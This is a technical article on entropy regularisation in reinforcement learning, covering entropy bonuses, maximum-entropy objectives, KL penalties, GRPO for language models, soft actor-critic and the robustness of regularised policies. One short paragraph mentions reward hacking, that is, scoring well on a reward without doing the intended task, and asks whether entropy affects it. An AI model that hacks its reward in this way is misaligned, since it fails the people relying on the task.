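# Entropy regularisation in reinforcement learning and its effect on learned behaviour

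## What is entropy regularisation?

Entropy regularisation is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its basic form adds a bonus to the training objective for keeping the system's choices random. The term also covers other methods that stop those choices from becoming deterministic too early. Researchers first used the technique to keep small neural networks searching for better answers, and it later became a standard part of simulated robot control. Researchers now also use it when training language models to reason, where the randomness of a model's output can fall rapidly.

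### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. At each moment the arm is in some state, which includes its joint angles and the cup's position, and it takes an action, such as a small turn of one motor. The action changes the state, and the robot receives a reward, which might be 1 once the cup stands on the shelf and 0 until then. The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

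The return alone is a poor guide to how good an action is, because almost any action works from an easy starting position. Most algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better an action scored than the policy's average in that situation. If the arm succeeds 60% of the time from a certain position, but 80% of the time after turning left, then turning left has an advantage of 0.2. A policy-gradient method samples actions, estimates their advantages, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

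*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail how the same terms apply to language models. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The policy is the language model itself, which computes a probability for every possible next token. Unlike the robot's environment, the model's is deterministic. The next state is the old text plus the new token, so all the randomness in a response comes from the policy. The reward is usually sparse and tends to arrive only once, when the response is complete, so hundreds or thousands of token choices share a single reward.

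### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The formula is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the options, and the unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If a policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, and the entropy is about 0.80 nats. A policy that always took the first action would have an entropy of zero, and one that chose evenly among the three would have the maximum, log 3, or about 1.10 nats. The exponential of the entropy is more intuitive. Here e^0.80 is about 2.2, so the original policy is about as unpredictable as a fair choice among 2.2 options.

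### Entropy bonus, maximum-entropy objective and KL penalty

Three different terms often go by the name of entropy regularisation, and they do not have the same effect.

The simplest is the entropy bonus. At each policy-gradient step the algorithm also pushes the policy towards higher entropy in the states it has just visited. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it in A3C, an algorithm that learned Atari games and simulated motor control. With α for the weight of the bonus, the update direction is

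∇ log π(a|s) · (R − V(s)) + α ∇H(π(·|s))

where R is the return, V(s) is the estimated average return from state s, and the difference between them estimates the advantage. Mnih and colleagues found that the bonus improved exploration by discouraging early convergence on deterministic policies that were not the best available.

This update raises entropy in the present state, but it gives an action no credit for leading to a state where the policy will have many good options. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning (MaxEnt RL) does give that credit. It puts entropy into the return itself, so the quantity to maximise is

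J(π) = Σ E[ r(s, a) + α H(π(·|s)) ]

summed over every step. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, called the one-step version "naive" and this one "proper". They offered the intuition of mental effort: departing from a default way of acting costs effort, and the naive version charges an action only for the effort of the moment, ignoring the effort it will require later.

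In an example from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a driver can get from A to B by three equally good routes. At the first junction, one road is a complete route and the other divides again into two. The one-step bonus leads the policy to split 50–50 at each junction, so the routes get probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. Under the maximum-entropy objective, each route gets one third, because the choice still to come counts as value and makes the road that divides again worth more at the first junction.

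In practice, the difference between the naive and proper versions can be small. Schulman and colleagues compared them on Atari games, using a coefficient of 0.01 and 320 million frames of training. The proper version did as well as the naive one, or possibly better. They had tuned the settings only for the naive version, which if anything put the proper version at a disadvantage, but they ran only three random seeds per game.

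The last of the three is the KL penalty, which measures the policy against a fixed reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a|s) log [ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ]

and it is zero only when the two policies agree. The objective subtracts β times this quantity. Now let the reference be uniform, with probability 1/n for each of n actions. The logarithm becomes log π(a|s) + log n, and averaging over the policy gives

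D(π‖uniform) = log n − H(π)

For the three-action policy above, the divergence is 1.10 − 0.80, or about 0.30 nats. Penalising divergence from a uniform reference is therefore the same as adding an entropy bonus, apart from the constant log n.

The constant doesn't affect a single decision, but it may matter a good deal when the policy can influence episode length, because a positive constant at every step makes long episodes worth more. Schulman and colleagues compared the two forms in soft Q-learning, a method that learns values with the entropy term included. On Atari, the entropy-bonus form did slightly better than the standard algorithm and the KL form did worse. They suspected that the benefit came from the constant rather than from entropy. An improvement under an entropy term is therefore not necessarily an effect of randomness.

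For language models, the reference is almost never uniform. It is usually the model before reinforcement learning, which changes the penalty's effect. Suppose the reference is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the policy drifts to an even split among the three actions. An entropy bonus gives this policy the maximum reward, 1.10α, while a KL penalty subtracts about 0.32β. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, which can raise or lower entropy depending on where the policy has moved. *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026), a review of the field, accordingly reserves "entropy regularization" mainly for terms that reward entropy directly and uses "KL regularization" for terms relative to another distribution.

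### The entropy of a token and the entropy of a response

For a language model, "entropy" can also refer to either individual tokens or whole responses. Training curves show token-level entropy, which is the entropy of the next-token distribution averaged over the tokens of the model's responses. The entropy of a whole response measures how spread out the model's distribution is over complete texts. By the chain rule of information theory, it equals the sum, over positions, of the expected entropy of the next token given the text so far.

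A response of 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.3 nats per token has a total entropy of about 300 nats, equivalent to an even choice among e^300, or roughly 10^130, different texts. Yet all of these texts may solve the problem in the same way. Suppose a model begins each solution by choosing evenly between an algebraic and a geometric approach. That choice accounts for log 2, or about 0.69 nats, of the 300. If training eliminates the geometric approach but leaves the wording as varied as before, the average token-level entropy falls from 0.3000 to 0.2993 nats, which is too small a change to notice on a training curve.

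Token-level entropy is a weak measure of how many strategies a model has. Taricco argues that a model can have high entropy over stylistic variants and filler without reasoning in diverse ways, and that it can give diverse responses with modest token-level entropy if the uncertainty is at the points where solutions branch. Calculating entropy over whole responses exactly would require summing over all possible responses, which is infeasible at realistic lengths, so researchers use substitutes such as counting distinct answers or comparing the meanings of sampled texts.

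### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

Most of the recent work on entropy in language models concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for the later stages of training open language models. Earlier methods scored responses with a reward model, a second neural network trained on human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checker, which might compare a response with the known answer to a mathematics problem or run unit tests on a program. The *Tulu 3* objective is the checker's score minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model.

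The algorithm that much of this work uses is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor PPO estimates advantages with a value model, typically about as large as the language model itself, and GRPO does without one. For each question the current model writes a group of responses, and each response receives a reward. The advantage of response i is its reward relative to the group:

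A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight responses to a question are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. When the reward depends only on the final outcome, every token in a response gets that response's advantage, regardless of how much the token contributed to the answer. If all eight responses are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes no reward signal.

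The algorithm then raises or lowers token probabilities accordingly. A clipping rule limits the incentive to move any one probability far in a single round. Shao and colleagues also subtracted a KL penalty with β = 0.04, sampled 64 responses per question, and still used a learned reward model. Their 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

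PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token. The return for an early token therefore includes penalties for divergence later in the response. GRPO instead applies the penalty directly to the loss, token by token. The proper and naive entropy terms differ in the same way.

The KL penalty is optional in some later work on GRPO. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives it a coefficient that may be zero, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it. Neither version has an entropy bonus, so without the KL penalty the objective has no term for the spread of the policy, and any change in entropy is a by-product of the rewards and the clipping rule.

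### A short history

The entropy bonus predates deep learning. Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested variants of REINFORCE, the original policy-gradient method, by using them to find the maxima of several known functions. One variant tried to maximise entropy and did especially well on tasks with a hierarchical structure. Mnih and colleagues credited this work when they added the bonus to A3C 25 years later.

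A second line of work began with inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what people are trying to achieve from what they do. Many policies fit any given set of demonstrations. In a 2008 paper, Ziebart and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University resolved this ambiguity by choosing the distribution over behaviours with the highest entropy among those that matched the demonstrations, reasoning that this added no assumptions beyond the data. They trained their model on GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Its predicted routes overlapped with 78.8% of the distance of unseen trips, compared with 77.3% for a model that assigned probabilities junction by junction.

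Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended the idea to settings where the outcomes of actions are uncertain. They maximised the sum of the entropies of the individual actions, each conditioned only on what the agent had seen by then. This sum is the entropy term in the MaxEnt objective. They also proved that the resulting distribution has the smallest worst-case log-loss in predicting the agent's actions. Discussion of robustness in this field goes back partly to that theorem, but the theorem covers only the prediction of behaviour when the environment's dynamics are known. It does not directly establish how much reward a policy will collect after the environment changes.

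Soft actor-critic, a robot-control algorithm, combined the two lines of work by training a stochastic policy on the full MaxEnt objective while reusing old experience. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) reported in *Soft Actor-Critic* that it learned simulated control tasks faster than earlier methods and gave very similar results across random seeds.

### The claims at issue

Haarnoja and colleagues also made broader claims for the objective, including that maximum-entropy policies are "robust in the face of model and estimation errors", which they credited to Ziebart's *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). This conflates at least two situations, one where the designers wrote down the wrong reward and one where the environment differs from the training environment. A guarantee for one situation need not hold for the other.

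They also argued that a maximum-entropy policy can keep several near-optimal ways of acting where an ordinary policy would settle on one. For language models, the hope is that higher entropy similarly preserves different routes to a solution. Taricco warns that training that concentrates the policy too aggressively may improve accuracy on a single attempt but worsen pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Whether keeping token-level entropy high prevents this has to be tested, because token-level entropy is a poor measure of the variety of strategies.

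Entropy regularisation could either reduce or increase reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as written without doing the task its designers intended. A policy that stays random commits less completely to any one exploit, but it also explores more widely and may find exploits that a narrower search would miss.

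## How does the entropy term change which policy is best?

In an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with fully visible states, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, taking an action with the highest expected return in every state. Once entropy counts as part of the return, the best policy is stochastic. It may also lead to states that the ordinary optimum would avoid, because the freedom to act randomly there adds to the return.

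### Soft values and the Boltzmann policy

Take one state s with a finite number of actions. Let Q(s,a) be the soft Q-value of an action, which is the expected total of rewards and entropy bonuses after taking a and then following the policy. It includes the reward for a itself and the entropy of every later step. It leaves out the entropy in s, because the choice in s has already happened. The best policy in s maximises

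Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + α H(π(·|s))

The first term favours the action with the highest Q-value and the second favours an even spread. To find the best compromise, define Z(s) = Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α) and a distribution p(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Z(s). Taking logarithms gives Q(s,a) = α log p(a|s) + α log Z(s), and substituting this for Q turns the objective into

α log Z(s) − α D(π‖p)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals p. The maximum is therefore α log Z(s), and only p reaches it:

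π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/α)

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

The policy is a Boltzmann distribution, named after the physicist whose formula gives the probability of each energy level at a given temperature, and researchers accordingly call α the temperature. V(s) is the soft value of the state. It feeds back into the Q-values of earlier actions through

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state.

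The temperature sets an exchange rate between reward and probability. The odds of one action against another are exp of their difference in Q divided by α, so the policy takes an action worth α less than another about 37% as often. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 1, 0.9 and 0:

| α | Probabilities of the three actions | Soft value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99995, 0.00005, 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.731, 0.269, 0.00003 | 1.03 |
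| 1 | 0.440, 0.398, 0.162 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 0.345, 0.342, 0.313 | 11.63 |

As α goes to zero, the largest term dominates the sum, so the soft value approaches the highest Q-value and the policy approaches the ordinary greedy one. As α grows, the policy approaches a uniform choice and the soft value approaches the average Q-value plus α log n for n actions. Here that is 0.63 + 10.99, so nearly all of the value comes from entropy. The Q-values in the table are fixed, but in a task with many steps they also change with α because they include the policy's entropy in later states.

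The entropy term makes the best policy depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the best policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, but under the maximum-entropy objective it has the same effect as dividing α by ten. In their original work on soft actor-critic, Haarnoja and colleagues found that the algorithm was particularly sensitive to the reward scale, which was the only setting they had to tune.

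### Why several routes survive

Under an ordinary objective, a policy that always takes one of several equally good actions scores as well as a policy that mixes them. The entropy term makes the mixing policy score higher. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) list the regularised problem's unique optimal policy as an advantage of the method, since the ordinary problem may have many.

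The soft value also explains how the policy divides its probability over whole routes. A state with n equally good continuations, each worth q, has a soft value of q + α log n. For the driver with three equal routes, the road that divides again is worth α log 2 more than the other, so the policy takes it exp(log 2) = 2 times as often. A route that is slightly worse, by an amount d, still gets a share proportional to exp(−d/α).

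By the same arithmetic, the policy can take poorer routes more often than the best one if there are enough of them. Suppose there is one best route and a hundred others, each worth 4α less. Each of the others has a weight of e^−4 relative to the best, but together they have a weight of about 1.8, so the policy takes one of them about 65% of the time.

### Soft actor-critic, step by step

Computing soft values exactly requires a table of every state and action. Soft actor-critic (SAC) approximates them with neural networks: a critic that estimates soft Q-values and an actor that represents the policy. Most current implementations follow the version in Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, which repeats this loop:

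1. The actor samples an action in the environment. The algorithm stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience that it can use many times.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored steps. For each one it samples a next action a′ from the current policy and computes the target r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]. The last term is an estimate of the entropy in the next state, since −log π averages to the entropy. The critic's parameters then move to bring Q(s,a) closer to the target.
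3. The actor's parameters move to reduce α log π(a|s) − Q(s,a), averaged over the actor's own actions. Apart from a constant, this is α times the divergence of the actor from the Boltzmann policy.
4. The temperature α moves up or down according to the policy's entropy.

The algorithm has two critics and uses the smaller of their estimates, because an actor trained against one critic tends to drift towards actions whose value that critic overestimates. The targets come from slowly updated copies of the critics, so each update to a critic changes its targets only slightly.

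Haarnoja and colleagues proved that the idealised version of this procedure, with exact tables and a finite number of actions, converges to the best maximum-entropy policy among those the actor can represent. In practice, the actor is usually a Gaussian distribution over continuous actions, which limits it to policies with a single peak. The exact Boltzmann policy can split its probability between steering left and steering right around a tree. A Gaussian must either concentrate on one side or spread across both sides and the tree between them, so the algorithm does not fully preserve the optimal policy's ability to keep several routes.

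Step 4 removes the need to choose α by hand. The designer sets a target entropy instead, and the problem becomes one of maximising ordinary return subject to the policy's average entropy staying at or above the target. The temperature is the Lagrange multiplier of this constraint, meaning the price of violating it, and the algorithm adjusts it by minimising

J(α) = E[ −α log π(a|s) − α H_target ]

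The average of −log π is the entropy, so J equals α times the amount by which the entropy exceeds the target. Minimising J therefore lowers α when the entropy is above the target and raises it when the entropy is below.

The default entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions, so it is −8 for a robot with eight motors. The target can be negative because the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w, for example, has entropy log w, which is negative when w is less than 1. An entropy of −1 corresponds to a uniform distribution of width 0.37, or about 18% of a motor's range if the range runs from −1 to 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that safety-critical control may need a more conservative target.

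Because the constraint applies to the average over states, the policy can be more random in some states than in others, but the weight on entropy relative to reward is the same in every state.

On simulated control benchmarks with five random seeds, SAC roughly matched its competitors on the easier tasks and beat them by a wide margin on the harder ones. The version with automatic tuning did well in every environment. For these evaluations, Haarnoja and colleagues used the mean of the Gaussian policy instead of sampling from it, which in their earlier experiments could give better returns. Under this common practice, the policy a robot runs is deterministic, and the entropy term affects its behaviour by influencing the mean learned during training.

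### A smoother optimisation landscape

Exploration is the usual explanation for why training with randomness produces a better mean. A random policy visits more states and so finds rewards that a deterministic one would miss. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) argued that randomness also helps for another reason, which applies even when there is nothing left to discover.

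One experiment used a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a poorer one in another. The grid's dynamics were known, so the gradient of the expected return could be computed exactly, without sampling. Even so, training from about 25% of random starting points ended at the poorer reward. Incomplete exploration cannot explain these failures, because the exact gradient accounts for every state and action. Adding an entropy bonus and reducing it to zero during training eliminated them.

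Ahmed and colleagues attributed this to the shape of the objective as a function of the policy's parameters. The objective was almost flat around the poorer solution, and a valley of bad policies separated that solution from the better one. A nearly deterministic policy almost always takes the same action in a given state, so a small change in its parameters barely affects its return. When they made the policy more random and added the entropy term, the objective increased in many directions from the poorer solution, and a smooth path connected the two solutions.

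The researchers then set the spread σ of a Gaussian policy directly in simulated robots. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Walker, a two-legged one, policies with a higher spread learned faster and ended with 2 to 8 times the reward of those with σ = 0.1, even though the researchers removed the randomness before scoring them. The best learning rate at σ = 1 was ten times that at σ = 0.1, which fits a landscape whose curvature varies less. In HalfCheetah, a robot with similar mechanics, the spread made little difference to the final reward or the landscape.

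The evidence for smoothing in the robot tasks is qualitative and comes from small linear policies, five seeds per setting, and straight-line slices through a space of hundreds of dimensions. Ahmed and colleagues called the effect specific to the environment. In the grid, the entropy bonus was temporary, so it changed how training proceeded, but the objective was the ordinary one again by the end. An entropy term that stays in place also changes which policy is best.

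### When soft values favour the wrong action

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows how this can go wrong with an example small enough to solve by hand. The agent's first action is any number from −1 to 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad state. In either state, the agent picks one more number from the same range and the episode ends. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1.

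The ordinary solution is to go to the good state and then choose a number near zero, for a return of 1. Now set α = 1 and ignore discounting. For continuous actions an integral replaces the sum in the soft value. In the good state, the successful interval has width 0.2 and contributes 0.2·e, while the failing actions contribute almost nothing because e^−20 is so small:

V(good) = log(0.2·e) = 1 + log 0.2 ≈ −0.61

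In the bad state all actions are equally good, so the integral is 2·e^−1:

V(bad) = −1 + log 2 ≈ −0.31

The bad state has the higher soft value. Its reward is 2 lower, but the policy there can spread over an interval ten times as wide, which adds log 10, or about 2.30, to the entropy.

The exact Boltzmann policy goes to the bad state with odds of 2·e^−1 to 0.2·e, or in 57.5% of episodes, for an average return of about −0.15. SAC with a Gaussian actor did worse. The mean of its policy settled in the middle of the half of the action range that leads to the bad state, and almost every episode ended there. Restricting the policy to a Gaussian also widened the gap between the two soft values. In the good state, the actor learned a distribution narrower than the successful interval, which lowered its entropy further, and the starting values became about −1.70 for the good side and −0.49 for the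 bad. PPO, which Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned the correct action.

The one-step entropy bonus would not cause this error, because the choice would then be based on returns of about 1 and −1. With α = 1, the policy would go to the good state about 88% of the time. The error comes from counting future entropy as value, which also lets the maximum-entropy policy choose each of the driver's three routes equally often.

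Lowering the temperature also corrects the error. For general α, the two soft values are 1 + α log 0.2 and −1 + α log 2, which are equal when α = 2 / log 10, or about 0.87. Below that, the policy prefers the good state. At α = 0.2, the exact policy would choose the bad state less than once in 2,000 episodes. However, designers cannot treat 0.87 as a safe threshold in general, because only the ratio of reward to temperature matters. Zhang and colleagues note that multiplying the rewards by α recreates the error at any temperature. They also show that, for any α, the bad state can have a lower reward than success and the maximum-entropy policy will still prefer it.

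### The bifurcation theorem

Zhang and colleagues generalised the example to any task with continuous actions. They prove that for any state s and any distribution over the actions available there, however bad, one can extend the task so that the maximum-entropy policy in s becomes exactly that distribution, while the policy in every other original state stays the same.

The construction inserts a new state between s and each state that could follow it. In the new state, one interval of actions leads on to the original destination and another leads to a dead end, hence the name "entropic bifurcation extension". If the two intervals have widths w₁ and w₂ and their actions have Q-values Q₁ and Q₂, the soft value of the new state is

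α log( w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α) )

A designer can give the new state any soft value by adjusting the widths and the dead end's reward, and so make the action leading to it as attractive as desired. A suitable reward for continuing leaves the ordinary optimal policy unchanged. If the designer repeats this construction at every state, the maximum-entropy policy in the resulting task has the same return as the worst policy in the original task, while the best policy's return stays the same.

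The error is present even at convergence, because the algorithm has correctly solved the maximum-entropy problem. More data, better exploration, a more accurate network or longer training would not correct it. The theorem shows that such a trap can be built for any given α, but it does not imply that these traps are common. It is also consistent with the limit derived above, in which the policy for a fixed task approaches the ordinary optimum as α goes to zero.

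### Soft actor-critic against PPO

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC, with α fixed at 0.2, and PPO in six simulated environments, with five random seeds each, to test whether the problem arises in tasks that weren't designed to show it. SAC did worse than PPO in three that require precise control: Vehicle, where a car follows a curved track at speed; Quadrotor, where a drone with four independently controlled rotors follows a path; and Opencat, a four-legged robot. SAC did better in Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing upright and balance; Obstacle2D, where the agent must get around a wall; and Hopper.

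SAC failed every time when it controlled all four of the drone's rotors, while PPO succeeded. When the researchers simplified the drone by fixing two of its rotors, SAC learned the task quickly.

SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, including SAC's reuse of old experience, so the scores alone can't show what caused the difference. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second critic on the same data without the entropy terms in its targets. In a state where the car was about to leave the track, this plain critic gave high values only to a small region of actions, which steered the car back while braking. The soft critic gave high values to a broad region elsewhere, and the SAC policy drove further off course. As in the bad state of the toy example, many actions in the states beyond the track were about equally poor, so the policy could choose randomly among them.

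The distortion helped in Obstacle2D. Moving straight at the wall earned an immediate reward for getting closer to the goal, and PPO's policy narrowed around that action before it found a way past. The entropy in SAC's values shifted its policy towards the ends of the wall. In Hopper, SAC at one stage of training favoured a risky forward lean over the more stable poses to which the plain critic gave higher values, and this led to better rewards later.

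The most direct test was a variant called SAC-AdaEnt. It trains soft and plain critics together, samples several actions in each state, and measures how similar the two sets of values are. If the similarity falls below a threshold, the actor uses the plain values in that state. Zhang and colleagues also applied the idea to soft Q-learning. In these results, higher scores are better and the ranges are standard deviations:

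| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

The improvement on Quadrotor is fairly clear and supports the claim that soft values were causing the failure. The average also improved on Vehicle, but the ranges overlap a good deal. Automatic tuning was not a reliable substitute, since it helped on Vehicle but hurt on Quadrotor, and it did not outperform PPO on the precision tasks. One would expect this if the problem occurs in particular states, because automatic tuning sets one temperature for all of them.

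Zhang and colleagues do not propose SAC-AdaEnt as a practical algorithm. Comparing the two sets of values requires a good estimate of each across the whole range of actions, which is unrealistic when actions have many dimensions.

### Should future entropy count as value?

A simpler remedy is to leave entropy out of the critic everywhere. The actor is still rewarded for randomness in the present state, but no action gains value from randomness later on. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) tested this in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* with a version of SAC called SACLite, which performed as well as the full algorithm or better. They also found that in tasks whose episodes can end early, the entropy reward could cause failures by making a policy too optimistic or too pessimistic. Positive entropy at every step rewards the policy for prolonging the episode, while negative entropy, which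 is normal for continuous actions, penalises it for doing so. Their other version, SACZero, kept the entropy reward in the critic but shifted its average to zero.

The evidence is stronger for discrete actions. The discrete version of SAC performs poorly on Atari games, and in *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025) traced this mainly to entropy in the critic. They removed only this entropy, keeping the entropy term in the actor and the automatic tuning. Performance rose substantially across 20 games with five seeds each. On a scale where 1 is human-level play, the modified algorithm had an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) of 0.92, compared with 0.78 for DQN, a standard Atari algorithm, and 0.68 for PPO.

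Asad and colleagues also found that with a fixed temperature, tuned separately for each game, the algorithm did well whether or not the critic included entropy, so the damage came from combining critic entropy with automatic temperature tuning. Removing entropy from both the actor and the critic reduced the score to about zero. Some of their other algorithms worked without any entropy term, but only when they took ten actor steps per update, with a penalty on divergence from the previous policy.

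Other results support keeping future entropy. Choe and Kim (2025), in *Maximum Entropy SoftMax Policy Gradient via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, suspected that the practical difficulty was managing the entropy reward, and they estimated the task and entropy parts of the return separately. Extending PPO to the full maximum-entropy objective this way improved its performance and generalisation in various environments. Kleuker and colleagues trained critics on returns that summed rewards and entropy over many steps, which earlier work had found unstable, and got better results than standard SAC, most clearly in continuous control. Their evaluation was unusually broad, with about 27,000 training runs on fourteen tasks. But all their critics included entropy, so the experiment doesn't show whether a critic without it would have done better still. Their standard benchmarks also didn't include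 a task like Vehicle or Quadrotor. New algorithms still count future entropy, including *FERPO* (2026), whose critic learns from returns that include the entropy terms.

In *Mind Your Entropy* (2025), Zhan, Wang and colleagues trained one critic on reward and another on future entropy, and replaced the entropy target for each step with a budget for the whole trajectory. SAC's usual tuning does not account for how entropy accumulates over time, as their method does. But they also argued that the usual tuning imposes the same randomness in every situation, which is an overstatement for SAC because its constraint applies to average entropy.

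Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, DSAC-E, scored 12,542 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 9,336 for SAC and 10,829 for DSAC-T, which it builds on. Its actor still adds future entropy to the value of an action, so an entropy trap remains possible in principle. Its strength depends on the entropy budget, which Zhan and colleagues set by hand. For the humanoid and the two-legged walker, which fall over easily when their actions are too random, they multiplied the usual negative target by 20, allowing those robots far less randomness than the others.

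## Is a maximum-entropy policy robust when the reward is wrong?

When the training reward is correct, a maximum-entropy policy usually collects less of it than an ordinary optimal policy, because it gives some probability to worse actions. The usual defence is that this randomness protects the policy if the reward is wrong. Several papers published between 2019 and 2022 proved versions of this claim, but only for a particular set of wrong rewards, which excludes some ordinary design mistakes.

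### Regularisation as a game against an adversary

Suppose an adversary sees the policy and then changes the reward from r to r′ to make the policy's return as low as possible. If the adversary could change the reward without limit, it could make the return arbitrarily low, so a useful theorem has to limit the changes, and such a limit can be derived from convex duality.

A convex function is the upper envelope of the flat planes that lie below it. Let Ω(π) be a convex penalty on the policy, such as its KL divergence from a reference. Each plane is a weighted sum of the action probabilities plus a constant, and expected reward is also a weighted sum of the action probabilities. A plane therefore works like a change in the rewards, Δr, together with a number Ω*(Δr) that fixes its height:

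Ω(π) = max over Δr of [ Σ π(a) Δr(a) − Ω*(Δr) ]

Subtracting both sides from the expected reward turns the maximum into a minimum:

Σ π(a) r(a) − Ω(π) = min over Δr of [ Σ π(a) (r(a) − Δr(a)) + Ω*(Δr) ]

The left side is the regularised objective. On the right, an adversary subtracts Δr from the reward and incurs a penalty Ω*(Δr). An agent that maximises the left side is therefore playing against this adversary, even if its designer did not intend it.

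Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a duality of this kind for sequential tasks with any concave objective. Their result also covers some forms of imitation learning. They showed that the regularised policy is an ordinary optimal policy for the adversary's reward, though not necessarily the only one.

### The robust set

For the KL penalty with weight α, the price can become a fixed limit. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derived the resulting robust set. For a single decision with reference policy π₀, it contains every reward r′ that satisfies

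Σ π₀(a) exp( (r(a) − r′(a)) / α ) ≤ 1

For every reward in this set, the policy's expected reward is at least the regularised value:

Σ π(a) r′(a) ≥ Σ π(a) r(a) − α D(π‖π₀)

The proof is short. Write x(a) for (r(a) − r′(a))/α. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

log Σ π₀(a) exp(x(a)) ≥ Σ π(a) x(a) − D(π‖π₀)

The constraint makes the left side zero or negative, so the average of x under the policy is at most D(π‖π₀). Multiplying by α shows that the policy loses at most α D(π‖π₀) when r′ replaces r.

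The adversary reaches this bound by choosing

r(a) − r′(a) = α log( π(a) / π₀(a) )

The worst-case change cuts the reward for actions that the policy takes more often than the reference does, and raises it for actions that the policy takes less often. In a sequential task, the same constraint applies in every state. If the policy is optimal for the regularised objective, the worst-case change equals the soft advantage of each action, Q(s,a) − V(s). Removing the advantages makes every action equally good, so the agent has no reason to change its probabilities. This indifference is familiar from equilibria in game theory, and Brekelmans and colleagues credit Ortega and Lee with showing it for single decisions in 2014.

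Brekelmans and colleagues plotted these changes in a small grid world where the agent earned 5 for reaching a reward pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. In the square to the left of the goal, the worst-case adversary cut the reward for moving right and raised the reward for moving up or down towards the water. Stronger regularisation protected against larger cuts but lowered the policy's guaranteed value.

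The robust set is not unique. Brekelmans and colleagues compare their set with one that Derman and colleagues derived in 2021, which limits each action's reward separately. The two sets have the same worst case but different shapes, and the Brekelmans set is larger.

### A two-armed bandit

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, illustrated the idea with a two-armed bandit, a single choice between two actions, with rewards of 2 and 1. With α = 1 and a reference that chooses evenly, the best regularised policy chooses the arm with reward 2 with probability 0.731 and the other with probability 0.269, a ratio of e² to e.

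The adversary changes the first arm's reward to 2 − log(0.731/0.5) and the second arm's to 1 − log(0.269/0.5), both about 1.62. The regularised value, log((e² + e)/2), is also about 1.62. The policy therefore earns at least 1.62 under every reward in the robust set, compared with 1.73 under the training reward.

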